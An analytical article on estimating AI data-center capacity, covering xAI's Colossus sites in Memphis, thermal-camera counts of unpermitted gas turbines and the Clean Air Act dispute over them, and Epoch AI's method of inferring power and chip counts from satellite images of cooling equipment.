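Epoch AI last updated its page after SpaceX filed, so its figure of 139 megawatts can't count as a successful prediction. Patel and Nishball published their figures in June 2024, so those can. Their estimate for the servers was within 2 percent of SpaceX's figure. Their rounded total of 150 megawatts was about 8 percent above Epoch AI's current number, and Patel's 155 was about 12 percent above it. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators*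 (2025) doubled Patel's figure to estimate that 200,000 chips would need at least 310 megawatts, before cooling. Epoch AI now lists 278 megawatts for that stage.

xAI reached that stage in February 2025, when by Musk's account it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the same chip with more memory. In July 2025 Musk put the total at 230,000, including 30,000 of the newer GB200s, as Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI raised its estimate of IT power to 340 megawatts. That September, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave nearly the same chip counts and put the site at about 300 megawatts.

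In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* an agreement that gave it all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that this meant more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) also gives over 220,000, a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s. SpaceX's filing gives a total of about 325,000 for Anthropic across both Memphis sites, which leaves roughly 100,000 for Colossus 2.

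The companies' figure of "over 220,000" processors is consistent with a total of 230,000. It also suggests that Musk's 30,000 GB200s were single processors. If they had been superchips, which have two processors each, the site would have had 260,000, and the companies would be unlikely to have advertised only "over 220,000". The outside estimators deserve little credit for getting the number of chips right, because Musk had already published the breakdown.

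The power figure is a slightly better test, but still a loose one. Anthropic gave only a minimum, so both 300 and 340 megawatts are consistent with it. It also didn't specify what the megawatts covered. Epoch AI presumes IT power. Server power would also fit, since 230,000 chips need about 317 megawatts at SpaceX's rates of about 1.3 kilowatts for each older chip and 1.9 for each GB200. Facility power is less likely, since the site would then need well over 340 megawatts at full load. The companies may also have been thinking of the site's grid connection, which is 300 megawatts according to the data firm Cleanview.

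### The chillers that disappeared in autumn 2025

Between July and September 2025, Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 fell from 340 to 268 megawatts of IT power and from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Nothing suggests that xAI had removed any chips. A satellite image from September 17 showed that the company had removed some air-cooled chillers, which use fans to release heat into the air, and was adding large cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water. A third substation looked finished but did not seem to be connected to the building.

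Epoch AI infers capacity from visible cooling, so its estimate falls if xAI removes chillers before the new towers are ready, even if every chip is still in place. The lower estimate could have been correct, since xAI would have had to slow or switch off some chips if it couldn't remove their heat. But xAI could also have had spare cooling, or brought the towers into use in stages as it removed the chillers. A still image can't distinguish between these cases. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, writing the day before the image was taken, described the cluster as fully operational.

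Epoch AI restored the full 340 megawatts from November 7 because the third substation was due to start supplying the building that fall, not because of a new observation of the cooling. MLGW (2025) had forecast that timing in May, subject to TVA's approval. An image from October 19 still showed construction beside the towers and in the substation yard. Visual confirmation came on February 11, 2026, when an image showed cables running from the substation to the building and only the cooling towers still in use. No company or utility has published how much power the site drew between September and November, so the dip may have been a real loss of capacity or only a change of equipment.

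## Counting gas turbines at the Memphis site with a thermal camera

Colossus 1 ran mainly on gas turbines parked outside the building until 150 megawatts of grid power arrived in May 2025. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit legal group, counted the turbines twice from the air. Photographs from the first flight showed 35, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. After Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were in use, SELC made a second flight with a thermal camera, and its images showed heat coming from 33.

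SELC was a party to the dispute, representing local groups and the civil rights organization NAACP, which opposed the turbines. In June 2025 it sent xAI formal notice of a possible lawsuit. But it published its images, so anyone can count the turbines for themselves.

### Two flights over South Memphis

No public record gave the number of turbines. In the summer of 2024, SELC asked the county health department for any permits at xAI's address. The department replied that it had no applications or meeting notes for the project, according to *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter SELC and local groups sent that August. SELC's lawyers therefore counted at least 18 turbines and three idle ones from satellite images alone. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines it described as permanent, Gas Outlook reported, so the application didn't show how many temporary ones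 were already there.

SELC made its first flight in March 2025 with SouthWings, a nonprofit that arranges flights for conservation groups. Photographs from the flight showed 35 turbines, which SELC calculated could generate 422 megawatts. Data Center Dynamics compared this with the 425-megawatt gas plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority runs in nearby Brownsville. On April 9 SELC and three local groups wrote to Michelle Taylor, the county's health director. Fifteen months later, Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited their letter in one he sent to Elon Musk.

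Some news outlets reported that xAI had permission to run 15 turbines when it had only applied for it. In the Reuters story *Gas guzzler*, Sriram described the permit correctly but noted that Reuters could not independently verify the allegations. xAI, the county and the Environmental Protection Agency did not immediately respond to Reuters's questions.

Within days, Mayor Paul Young, who was defending the project, confirmed the total. He said he had talked to the xAI team and that the site had 35 turbines, of which only 15 were in use, WREG reported. The dispute then shifted to how many were running. xAI's permit application was also for 15 turbines, so the mayor may have confused the turbines xAI wanted to keep with those it was using.

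Thermal images of the Memphis site showed that 33 of its 35 turbines were hot. The Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline of the dispute, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, dates the images to April 24, the day before the county's public hearing on the permit. A photographer took them from an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, according to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, an interview about a later investigation that copied the idea.

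### From a hot stack to a count

Counting the running turbines starts with ordinary photographs, which show how many turbines are on site in total. Each turbine at Colossus 1 was roughly the size of a semitrailer, and they stood in rows, so one could hide another from some angles. Photographs from several directions reduce the risk of missing one.

A thermal camera shows which turbines are hot. A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the expanding gas to turn a generator. The gas leaves through a stack at several hundred degrees Celsius and heats the metal around it. The camera records infrared radiation, so the stack of a running turbine looks much brighter than the stack of one that has been off all day.

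The analyst next compares the thermal image with an ordinary photograph and matches the bright spots to particular turbines. This prevents two common mistakes, counting a turbine with two hot parts twice and counting a hot transformer or a sunlit roof as a turbine. The count will still be too low if one stack is hidden behind another.

To estimate capacity, the analyst also has to identify each turbine's model and look up its rating. In 2024 SELC could do this for only four turbines, which were 16-megawatt SMT-130s made by Solar Turbines. Assuming 2.5 megawatts for each of the other 14 brought the total to 99 megawatts.

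The 2025 total of 422 megawatts is hard to reconcile with those ratings. If the same 18 turbines were still there, the other 17 must have supplied 323 megawatts, an average of 19 each. Either some of the new machines were larger than 16 megawatts, or the 14 small ones were rated higher than 2.5, or both. The mayor confirmed the number of turbines but not their capacity, so the number is better established.

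### What the heat can't show

A hot stack shows that a turbine is running or stopped only recently, because metal takes time to cool. In most circumstances, that cooling time is too short to reconcile the 33 hot stacks with the mayor's figure of 15 turbines in use. For his figure to be right, xAI would have had to shut down the other 18 shortly before the airplane arrived. It could have been rotating its turbines, running some while others rested, but it would have had to switch between them very quickly for 33 to be hot at once.

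The images are much weaker evidence of how much power the turbines were producing. A turbine at half power also has hot exhaust, and brightness in a thermal image varies with distance, viewing angle and the camera's settings. Operators often run several turbines below their maximum so that the others can compensate if one fails. The combined rating of the hot turbines is therefore an upper limit on the site's output, and the actual output may have been far lower.

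One flight also can't show how many hours a day the turbines ran. Thirty-three turbines could have been hot on April 24 because xAI was running a large training job that day, or because xAI ran that many every day.

Emissions depend on the fuel burned and on pollution controls, and a thermal image measures neither. Willison (2025) quotes a report that xAI had not fitted its temporary turbines with catalytic equipment that cuts nitrogen oxides in the exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2. In its 2024 letter, SELC separately estimated that the first 18 turbines could emit about 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make the site the ninth-largest source in the county. It used a supplier's guaranteed rate for the small turbines and a permit application for a similar turbine in West Virginia for the large ones. By April 2025, when the site had 35 turbines, SELC and its partners thought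 xAI was likely the largest industrial source in Memphis. Both rankings are based on potential emissions.

SELC's timeline also includes a study, reported by *Time*, that used NASA data to find that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 percent after xAI arrived. The rise is consistent with pollution from the turbines, but a before-and-after comparison alone can't separate their effect from that of traffic, weather or other plants.

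Descriptions of the thermal images became less careful as they spread. Gas Outlook was the most accurate, writing that heat from 33 turbines suggested they were operating. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC)'s May 8, 2025 press release, *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation*, stated that the images showed nearly all of them running. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* reported that, according to SELC, the images showed all the units in use.

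Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, took more precautions when it flew a thermal drone over xAI's turbines in Mississippi in January 2026. Its reporter Evan Simon showed the images to three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, and then reported a minimum count. According to Gillies, Floodlight also obtained emails between regulators and xAI's consultants that confirmed the number of turbines on the site. SELC's May release doesn't mention any outside review of the Memphis images. No comparable records existed in Memphis because the county had not required a permit.

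### Could 15 turbines have run the site?

The data center's electricity demand provides a check on the mayor's figure that does not depend on the images. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 200,000 chips that Musk had announced by then needed about 300 megawatts. The grid supplied 8 to 50 megawatts, so the turbines had to provide about 250 to 290.

SELC's figure of 422 megawatts for 35 turbines averages about 12 megawatts each. Fifteen average turbines could generate about 180 megawatts, well short of what the site needed. Even 15 of the 16-megawatt model would reach only 240. For the mayor to be right, xAI would have had to run its largest turbines at nearly full power with none in reserve, or leave many chips idle. Thirty-three average turbines could have met the demand at 63 to 73 percent of their combined rating.

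This calculation assumes that Musk's chip count was accurate and that the chips were busy, so it is weaker evidence than the images. But the two agree, and together they suggest that the turbines were producing perhaps 250 to 290 megawatts rather than the full 422.

A May 2025 statement from the Greater Memphis Chamber about the new grid connection also helps check the count. The Chamber said xAI was removing the temporary turbines that had powered the first phase of the data center, but about half of the operating turbines would stay to power the second phase until another substation was ready. The Chamber gave no numbers. If 33 had been operating, half would be 16 or 17, close to the 15 that xAI wanted to keep. If only 15 had been operating, half would be seven or eight, which at the average rating could supply less than 100 megawatts to a phase that probably needed about 150.

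The Chamber was not a neutral source either. It managed xAI's public relations in Memphis, according to ProPublica, and sent residents a mailer that named nine agencies as having regulatory authority over the data center. Two of them told reporters they had none. This record makes the Chamber's claims in xAI's favor unreliable, but its statement about the turbines, presumably unintentionally, supports xAI's opponents.

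### Fewer turbines by July

Counts of the turbines changed quickly after the grid connection:

| Date | Turbines on the site | Turbines in use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | At least 21 | Not established | Satellite images |
| March 2025 | 35 | Not established | Aerial photographs |
| Mid-April 2025 | 35 | 15 | Mayor, after talking to xAI |
| April 24, 2025 | 35 | 33 giving off heat | Thermal images |
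| Probably May or June 2025 | 21 | Not given | Mayor's television interview |
| July 1, 2025 | At least 24 | Not established | Satellite image |
| Mid-July 2025 | Not given | Only those with a permit | xAI statement |

WREG reported that Mayor Young gave the figure of 21 in an interview, where he also said xAI would keep 15 turbines for backup. He said he didn't know where environmental groups had got their figures of 45 to 90 turbines for xAI's second data center. SELC's May release had given a range of 40 to 90, citing a planning document by xAI's consultants.

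In June the NAACP announced that new satellite images showed xAI had removed some of its smaller turbines but had recently installed three larger ones. Those three might explain why the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) saw 24 turbines on July 1, when the mayor had reported 21. But the order of events is uncertain, and the mayor's number may have been wrong. The July 1 count appears in SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

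These later totals don't show whether the figure of 33 was correct, because a turbine that xAI removed in June could have been running or cold in April. Replacing small turbines with large ones can reduce the number of turbines without reducing the total power they can generate.

The health department granted the permit for 15 turbines on July 2. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that it expires on January 2, 2027. Shannon Lynn, xAI's environmental consultant, told WREG that the permit requires the company to keep records and periodically test the turbines' emissions, and that the county will inspect the turbines. These records could confirm a future thermal count, but not the one from April, because the turbines counted then had no permit.

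Two weeks later, xAI said it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was running only those covered by the permit, WREG reported. This is consistent with the 24 turbines seen on July 1, since decommissioned turbines can stay on the site until someone collects them. SELC's timeline also shows that xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after receiving SELC's notice in June.

Neither xAI nor the county seems to have confirmed or disputed that 33 turbines were running in April. xAI did not answer ProPublica's questions about the number. In July it called SELC's appeal against the permit "riddled with factual inaccuracies", but did not identify them or give another count. The county has argued with SELC about the law. In December the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, wrote that more than 30 temporary turbines had powered the data center, a figure that may come from SELC's count.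 xAI's fuel purchases or generator logs for April 24 would settle how many were running.

How xAI uses its 15 permitted turbines is also disputed. The Greater Memphis Chamber describes them as secondary emergency backup, while the NAACP (2025) points out that the permit allows xAI to run them around the clock. *'A different set of rules'* reports that Floodlight's drone images showed some of them operating in late January 2026. But a severe winter storm had just hit the area, and xAI had promised to reduce its use of grid power when the system was under strain, so the turbines could have been running as backup that week.

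### The law on temporary turbines

The legal dispute is over whether a turbine on a trailer is a "stationary source" of pollution, which needs an air permit, or a "nonroad engine", which the federal Clean Air Act exempts. Nonroad engines include construction machinery and some portable generators that stay in one place for less than a year.

xAI and local officials relied on that exemption. At a webinar hosted by the Chamber, Lynn argued that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit, according to E&E News' *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*. The mayor and the Chamber took the same view. The lawyer Wright summarizes a newspaper report in which the health director said that her agency had no jurisdiction until the 364 days had passed. The county repeated the nonroad argument in July 2025, when it answered public comments on the permit. Bobby White, the Chamber's chief government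 affairs officer, told ProPublica and its local partner MLK50 that xAI had essentially followed the law as it stood, and that people who wanted companies to behave differently should change the policy.

SELC's answer depends on the size of the turbines. Under the Clean Air Act, an engine is not a nonroad engine if it is subject to the federal emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover combustion turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, and they state that a turbine may be "stationary" even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The SMT-130's data sheet gives its fuel use as 9,630 Btu per kilowatt-hour:

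16,000 kW × 9,630 Btu per kWh ≈ 154 million Btu per hour

That is 15 times the threshold. At the same rate, a 2.5-megawatt turbine would burn about 24 million Btu an hour, still more than twice the threshold, so SELC's uncertainty about the smaller models did not affect its argument.

The thermal images made little difference to SELC's legal argument, which was that county rules required xAI to get a permit before installing a turbine, whether or not the turbine ran. The images mattered more to the public debate, because they contradicted the mayor the day before the hearing. They also had some bearing on the type of permit. The NAACP argued that the county should have treated the 15 turbines as a major change to a site that was already polluting, which would have brought stricter oversight. The county instead classified the data center as a new minor source of pollution.

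SELC also argued in June 2025 that xAI had exceeded the 364-day limit in any case. Its attorney Patrick Anderson made both points at a news conference covered by Fortune (2025). The argument about time is weaker for about 14 of the 35 turbines, which seem to have arrived after August 2024 and so had been there for less than ten months. If the limit applies to each turbine separately, they were still within it.

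The local appeal ended without a ruling on the exemption. On December 15, 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, the air pollution control board voted 6–1 to dismiss the case, as xAI and the health department had asked. According to SELC's timeline, the board dismissed it as moot, meaning there was no dispute left to decide.

A month later the EPA supported SELC's reading in a final rule on turbine emissions. Floodlight quotes the agency's warning that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Mississippi regulators, who were letting xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for its second data center, replied that the rule left the decision to the states.

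## Epoch AI's method for estimating power from cooling equipment

Thermal cameras helped settle how many turbines were running at Colossus 1, but many large data centers take their power from the grid and have no turbines to count. Because all data centers have to remove heat, their power can also be estimated from their cooling equipment. Epoch AI relies largely on this method for the public database of AI data centers it launched in November 2025. Its analysts identify a site's cooling equipment in satellite images, estimate how much heat it can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside.

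The database opened with 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and a year later it covered 96. Unlike SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI publishes its formulas and links a calculations sheet for every site, so outsiders can examine each step of the method. Some steps are much more reliable than others.

### Finding a site and dating it

Epoch AI's analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database, and then look for the building. *The New York Times*, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They have also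 found sites by accident, coming across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers in an Ohio business park while looking there for part of Meta's Prometheus data center. If images don't reveal a site, the analysts use AI tools to search for permits and other documents, which often give an address.

The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images with pixels about ten meters across, which is enough detail to date the clearing of land or the completion of a roof. Counting fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI buys these sharper images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, or pays for a satellite to take new ones, and sometimes adds video or thermal images from drones.

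It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI dated the opening of the first building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, to April 2024, six months after the roof was complete. Across the river in Iowa, Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* uses parked cars to estimate the date. The first building there had all its generators and cooling towers by the end of August 2024, but construction continued and almost no cars were parked outside. By February 2025, construction had stopped and many cars were parked there. Epoch AI chose November, roughly the midpoint, so the date could be wrong by about three months either way.

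Water vapor rising from a cooling tower is better evidence that the equipment is on, and Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* uses it for two buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also uses colored streaks over the fans at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Satellite cameras commonly record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan can leave a colored streak that a stationary one doesn't. Neither vapor nor streaks show how hard the equipment is working.

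### From fans to megawatts

The analysts must first identify the type of cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that modern AI data centers pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer halls. The heat then usually leaves through one of the two kinds of equipment seen at Colossus 1. Either a second water loop carries it to an evaporative cooling tower, or an air-cooled chiller blows outdoor air over hot refrigerant coils.

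Seen from above, a cooling tower has a few fans several meters across, while an air-cooled chiller has many small ones (24 on each unit at the Stargate site in Abilene). The difference matters for the power estimate because cooling towers evaporate water, which removes much more heat for the same airflow.

To turn what they see into megawatts, Epoch AI's analysts collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Chillers and cooling towers have separate versions. Two short formulas complete the estimate:

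IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling equipment has to remove somewhat more heat than the computers produce, because power supplies and lights also warm the building. The *cooling overhead* accounts for this extra heat. Facility power also includes the electricity that runs the cooling system, not all of which ends up as heat inside the building. Epoch AI therefore expects a site's cooling capacity to lie between its IT power and its facility power, so the overhead is more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

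If a site can remove 100 megawatts of heat and the overhead is 1.1, its IT power is about 91 megawatts. With Epoch AI's two default peak PUEs, 1.2 and 1.4, the facility power is 109 or 127 megawatts. The second estimate is about a sixth higher than the first, not counting any uncertainty about the fans.

The analysts replace the default values when they have better evidence. For example, they expect a higher ratio at air-cooled sites because air cools less efficiently than evaporating water. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ up to twofold in efficiency. Google's data centers, by contrast, averaged a PUE of only 1.09 in 2025.

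When the database launched, Epoch AI's main figure for each site was facility power, which it said was typically about 1.3 times IT power. The main figure is now IT power. A 2025 figure for a campus can therefore be about 30 percent higher than a 2026 figure even if the site has not changed and both estimates are correct.

### Seven towers in Omaha

Epoch AI's best public test of the cooling model comes from one building at Google's Omaha campus. Satellite images show seven cooling towers beside it, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts based on those dimensions, or about 15 megawatts per fan.

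A draft air permit provides a figure to compare with this. It gives the towers a nominal capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers conventionally allow 3 gallons a minute for each "cooling tower ton", a unit of heat removal equal to 15,000 British thermal units (Btu) an hour, or 4,396 watts:

144,480 / 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The model's answer is less than 1 percent lower, which is close for a calculation that starts from the size of the fans. But the permit gives a flow of water rather than an amount of heat, and the convention used to convert it assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. Three gallons of water weigh about 25 pounds, and cooling that much water by 10 degrees every minute removes about 15,000 Btu an hour. If Google designed the towers for a drop of 8 degrees, the same flow would carry away 169 megawatts, and with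 a drop of 12 degrees, 254 megawatts.

A larger problem is that the modeled cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts is 2.7 times the 79 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI lists for each Omaha building. Dividing that capacity by a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2 gives an IT power of 175 to 210 megawatts, so something other than the cooling overhead must account for most of the difference.

Spare towers are one likely reason for the gap. Operators install more cooling than they normally need so that a tower can fail or be cleaned without halting the computers. At Council Bluffs, where the buildings also have seven towers and an estimated 79 megawatts of IT power each, an image from January 2026 showed vapor coming from five of the seven towers at two buildings. Epoch AI took this to mean that the buildings were running close to full capacity, which would make the other two towers reserves.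 However, cooling is easier in winter, so Google may need more of the towers in summer. Five towers of the Omaha size would still have a modeled capacity of 150 megawatts, nearly twice the IT power. The remaining gap could come from operating temperatures, which Epoch AI says can make a unit's real capacity half or double the model's prediction.

The Omaha match is therefore good evidence that analysts can estimate a cooling tower's nominal capacity from its fans. It doesn't test whether they can use that capacity to estimate the computers' electrical power, the figure most readers want.

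Epoch AI uses the same figure, 79 megawatts, for each of nine Google buildings, three each at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs. If the figure is wrong for that design, the error affects all nine buildings, which total 711 megawatts. The figure has some support from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who in 2024 put Papillion at more than 250 megawatts of IT power, not far from Epoch AI's 237. But Google has confirmed neither estimate, and both may be based on the same permits.

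### From megawatts to chips and dollars

Once they have the IT power, the analysts estimate how many chips it could run:

Number of chips = IT power / (rated power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads, described earlier, cover the other parts inside a server and the equipment between servers. Epoch AI works out the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For all other chips, including Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 system. Google builds its servers differently, so this factor may not fit them well.

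Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each to get the site's computing capacity, which it converts into H100-equivalents. To estimate the cost, it multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works.

For example, *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's automatic record of changes to the database, lists 210 megawatts of IT power and about 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses. That is 1.67 kilowatts per chip. Dividing that by 1.74 gives about 960 watts for the chip itself. The site's capacity is 293,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.33 per chip. At $38 million per megawatt, the site's cost is $8.0 billion.

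The method is weakest at identifying the type of chip, which the analysts usually infer from the owner's recent purchases. They assume a mixture of TPU v6e and v7 for a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025. Occasionally the cooling equipment provides evidence. At Abilene, slightly larger chillers on otherwise identical buildings suggested servers that used slightly more power, consistent with Nvidia's newer B300.

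Google's three campuses on the Iowa–Nebraska border show how much depends on this choice:

| Google campus | Estimated opening dates | IT power | Estimated cost | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion | January 2023 to August 2024 | 237 MW | $9.0 billion | 101,000 |
| Omaha | April 2024 to June 2026 | 237 MW | $9.0 billion | 199,000 |
| Council Bluffs (East) | November 2024 to July 2026 | 237 MW | $9.0 billion | 339,000 |

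Epoch AI estimates that Council Bluffs has more than three times the computing capacity of Papillion on the same power, because its buildings opened later and Epoch AI assumes they contain newer chips. If Google has since replaced the older chips at Papillion, the true difference is smaller.

Small differences in dates can also change the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the third building at Omaha opened on June 30, 2026, and added 111,000 H100-equivalents. The third building at Council Bluffs, which the analysts confirmed was operating on July 7, has the same IT power but added 160,000, or 44 percent more. The most likely explanation is that the two dates fall in different quarters, so the method assigns the buildings different mixtures of chips. Google is unlikely to have changed its equipment that much in a week.

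Revisions show the same weakness. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after changing its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

A building may also contain fewer chips than it can hold. For a planned building at Horinger that can reportedly support 100,000 chips, Epoch AI multiplies that number by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. Few sites have a published figure for the share of racks in use.

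Epoch AI labels the type and the quantity of chips separately, each as either "Company disclosure" or "Estimate", so readers can tell which numbers are inferred. It also labels its identification of a site's owners and users as confident, likely or speculative.

The cost estimates need no such label because Epoch AI calculates them all in the same way. Each estimate depends only on the site's IT power, which is why all three Google campuses come out at $9.0 billion. Epoch AI argues that the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat, so one rate is adequate for old and new sites. It acknowledges that real costs vary with the hardware, the price the buyer negotiated, local wages and tax breaks. The rate at launch was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Divided by 1.14 to convert it to IT power, that is about $38.6 billion, close to today's $38 billion.

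### How close the estimates come

Epoch AI checked its cooling model against a site's actual cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it compared the model's predictions with another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Based on further analysis, Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For a site listed at 100 megawatts, this means an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts. The manufacturers' specifications could allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI has not seen any that large.

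The range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data, and the largest error was greater before the tuning. A fair test would use sites that the analysts had not seen when they tuned it.

The reference values also have errors. A count of chips is usually better evidence of IT power than a count of fans, but converting it to power still requires the rated power of each server and the factor of 1.14. If the company exaggerated its chip count, the analysts would have adjusted the model toward a wrong answer. Only the two cases with known cooling capacity avoid this problem, and two are too few to show how the model performs across companies, climates and designs.

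The factor of 1.4 is a more cautious guide. It implies that across 96 sites, about 19 estimates are off by more than that. These errors wouldn't necessarily cancel in a total, because a mistake about a common design would push many estimates in the same direction.

An analyst writing for the Federation of American Scientists, who had worked on the project as a fellow and disclosed this, assesses the method more favorably. The analyst reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, and calls this in line with the published expectation of 300. But the same range would also have included 210 or 490. From cooling equipment alone, an observer could have told that Colossus 1 was one of the largest AI sites of its time, but not whether xAI had power for 150,000 chips or 300,000.

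Epoch AI prefers to combine sources. For Abilene, it had six, which gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and it settled on 147. When independent sources agree, the estimate deserves more trust than the cooling model's error range suggests.

Capacity is the most power a site can draw, so even a perfect estimate of it would not show how much electricity the site uses. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. News reports often confuse the two. TechSpot wrote that Meta's Prometheus site "draws roughly 691 megawatts", but that figure was an estimate of its capacity. At 60 to 80 percent, its average use would be 415 to 553 megawatts.

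### Microsoft's dry fans in Wisconsin

The model's worst known failure was at Fairwater, Microsoft's AI campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI's analysts applied the version for evaporative cooling towers to a building there and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they judged unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the cooling units were air-cooled condensers.

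The mistake is easy to understand because, from above, Microsoft's fans look much like the 5.5-meter ones on Google's towers in Omaha, although no water evaporates beneath them. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 meters) across, that blow air over heat-exchanger fins along the outside of the building. Water circulates behind the fins in a closed loop that Microsoft filled once, during construction.

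Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power. If all 172 fans serve that building, each supports about 2.1 megawatts of computing equipment. At Omaha, each fan supports 5.6 megawatts, even when the spare towers are included. In the model, each fan has a nominal cooling capacity of 15 megawatts.

An analyst could have caught the error from a document in which Microsoft (2025) told Wisconsin residents in October that its new facilities there would mostly use "zero-water cooling", which rules out evaporative towers for most of the load. Comparing the estimate with plans for the regional grid, however, might have made it look correct. The grid operator MISO was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, almost exactly Epoch AI's mistaken estimate for one building, but MISO's figure covered everything Microsoft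 was building in the area.

Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among the methods behind its Fairwater figures, which rely on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and its knowledge of chips. In late November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected a facility power of 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027 from four buildings, each using around a gigawatt, but cautioned that these estimates were more speculative than its others. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the current figure for the first building implies a facility power of 440 to 520 megawatts, about half the earlier estimate for each building. Microsoft has also changed its plans. Epoch AI now expects 11 buildings with a combined IT power of 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean a facility power of 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts.

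The comparison with Los Angeles was also weaker than the title suggests, because 3.3 gigawatts was the most the campus could draw, while the city's figure of about 2.4 gigawatts was its average use in 2023. If Fairwater ran at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, it would use 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts, about as much as Los Angeles.

Epoch AI predicted the opening date more accurately. When it launched the database, it forecast that the first phase would start operating in March 2026, and Microsoft announced the start on April 16. No one could have determined that date from satellite images, because the building already looked complete in January, when Microsoft's announcements indicated that it was not yet fully running.

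The cooling model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside to count, so Epoch AI treats them as outside its scope. This is a serious gap because Amazon's New Carlisle campus is the largest site in the database. If the buildings there follow the standard design, their power estimate has to come from other evidence, such as permits for backup generators. Plans for one data center Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as newer chips put more heat into each rack, which would move the fans outdoors, where satellites can see them.

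## The claim that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted that xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, was operational, calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI replied on January 19 that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 gigawatt until May. By its estimate, Colossus 2 lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, at full power.

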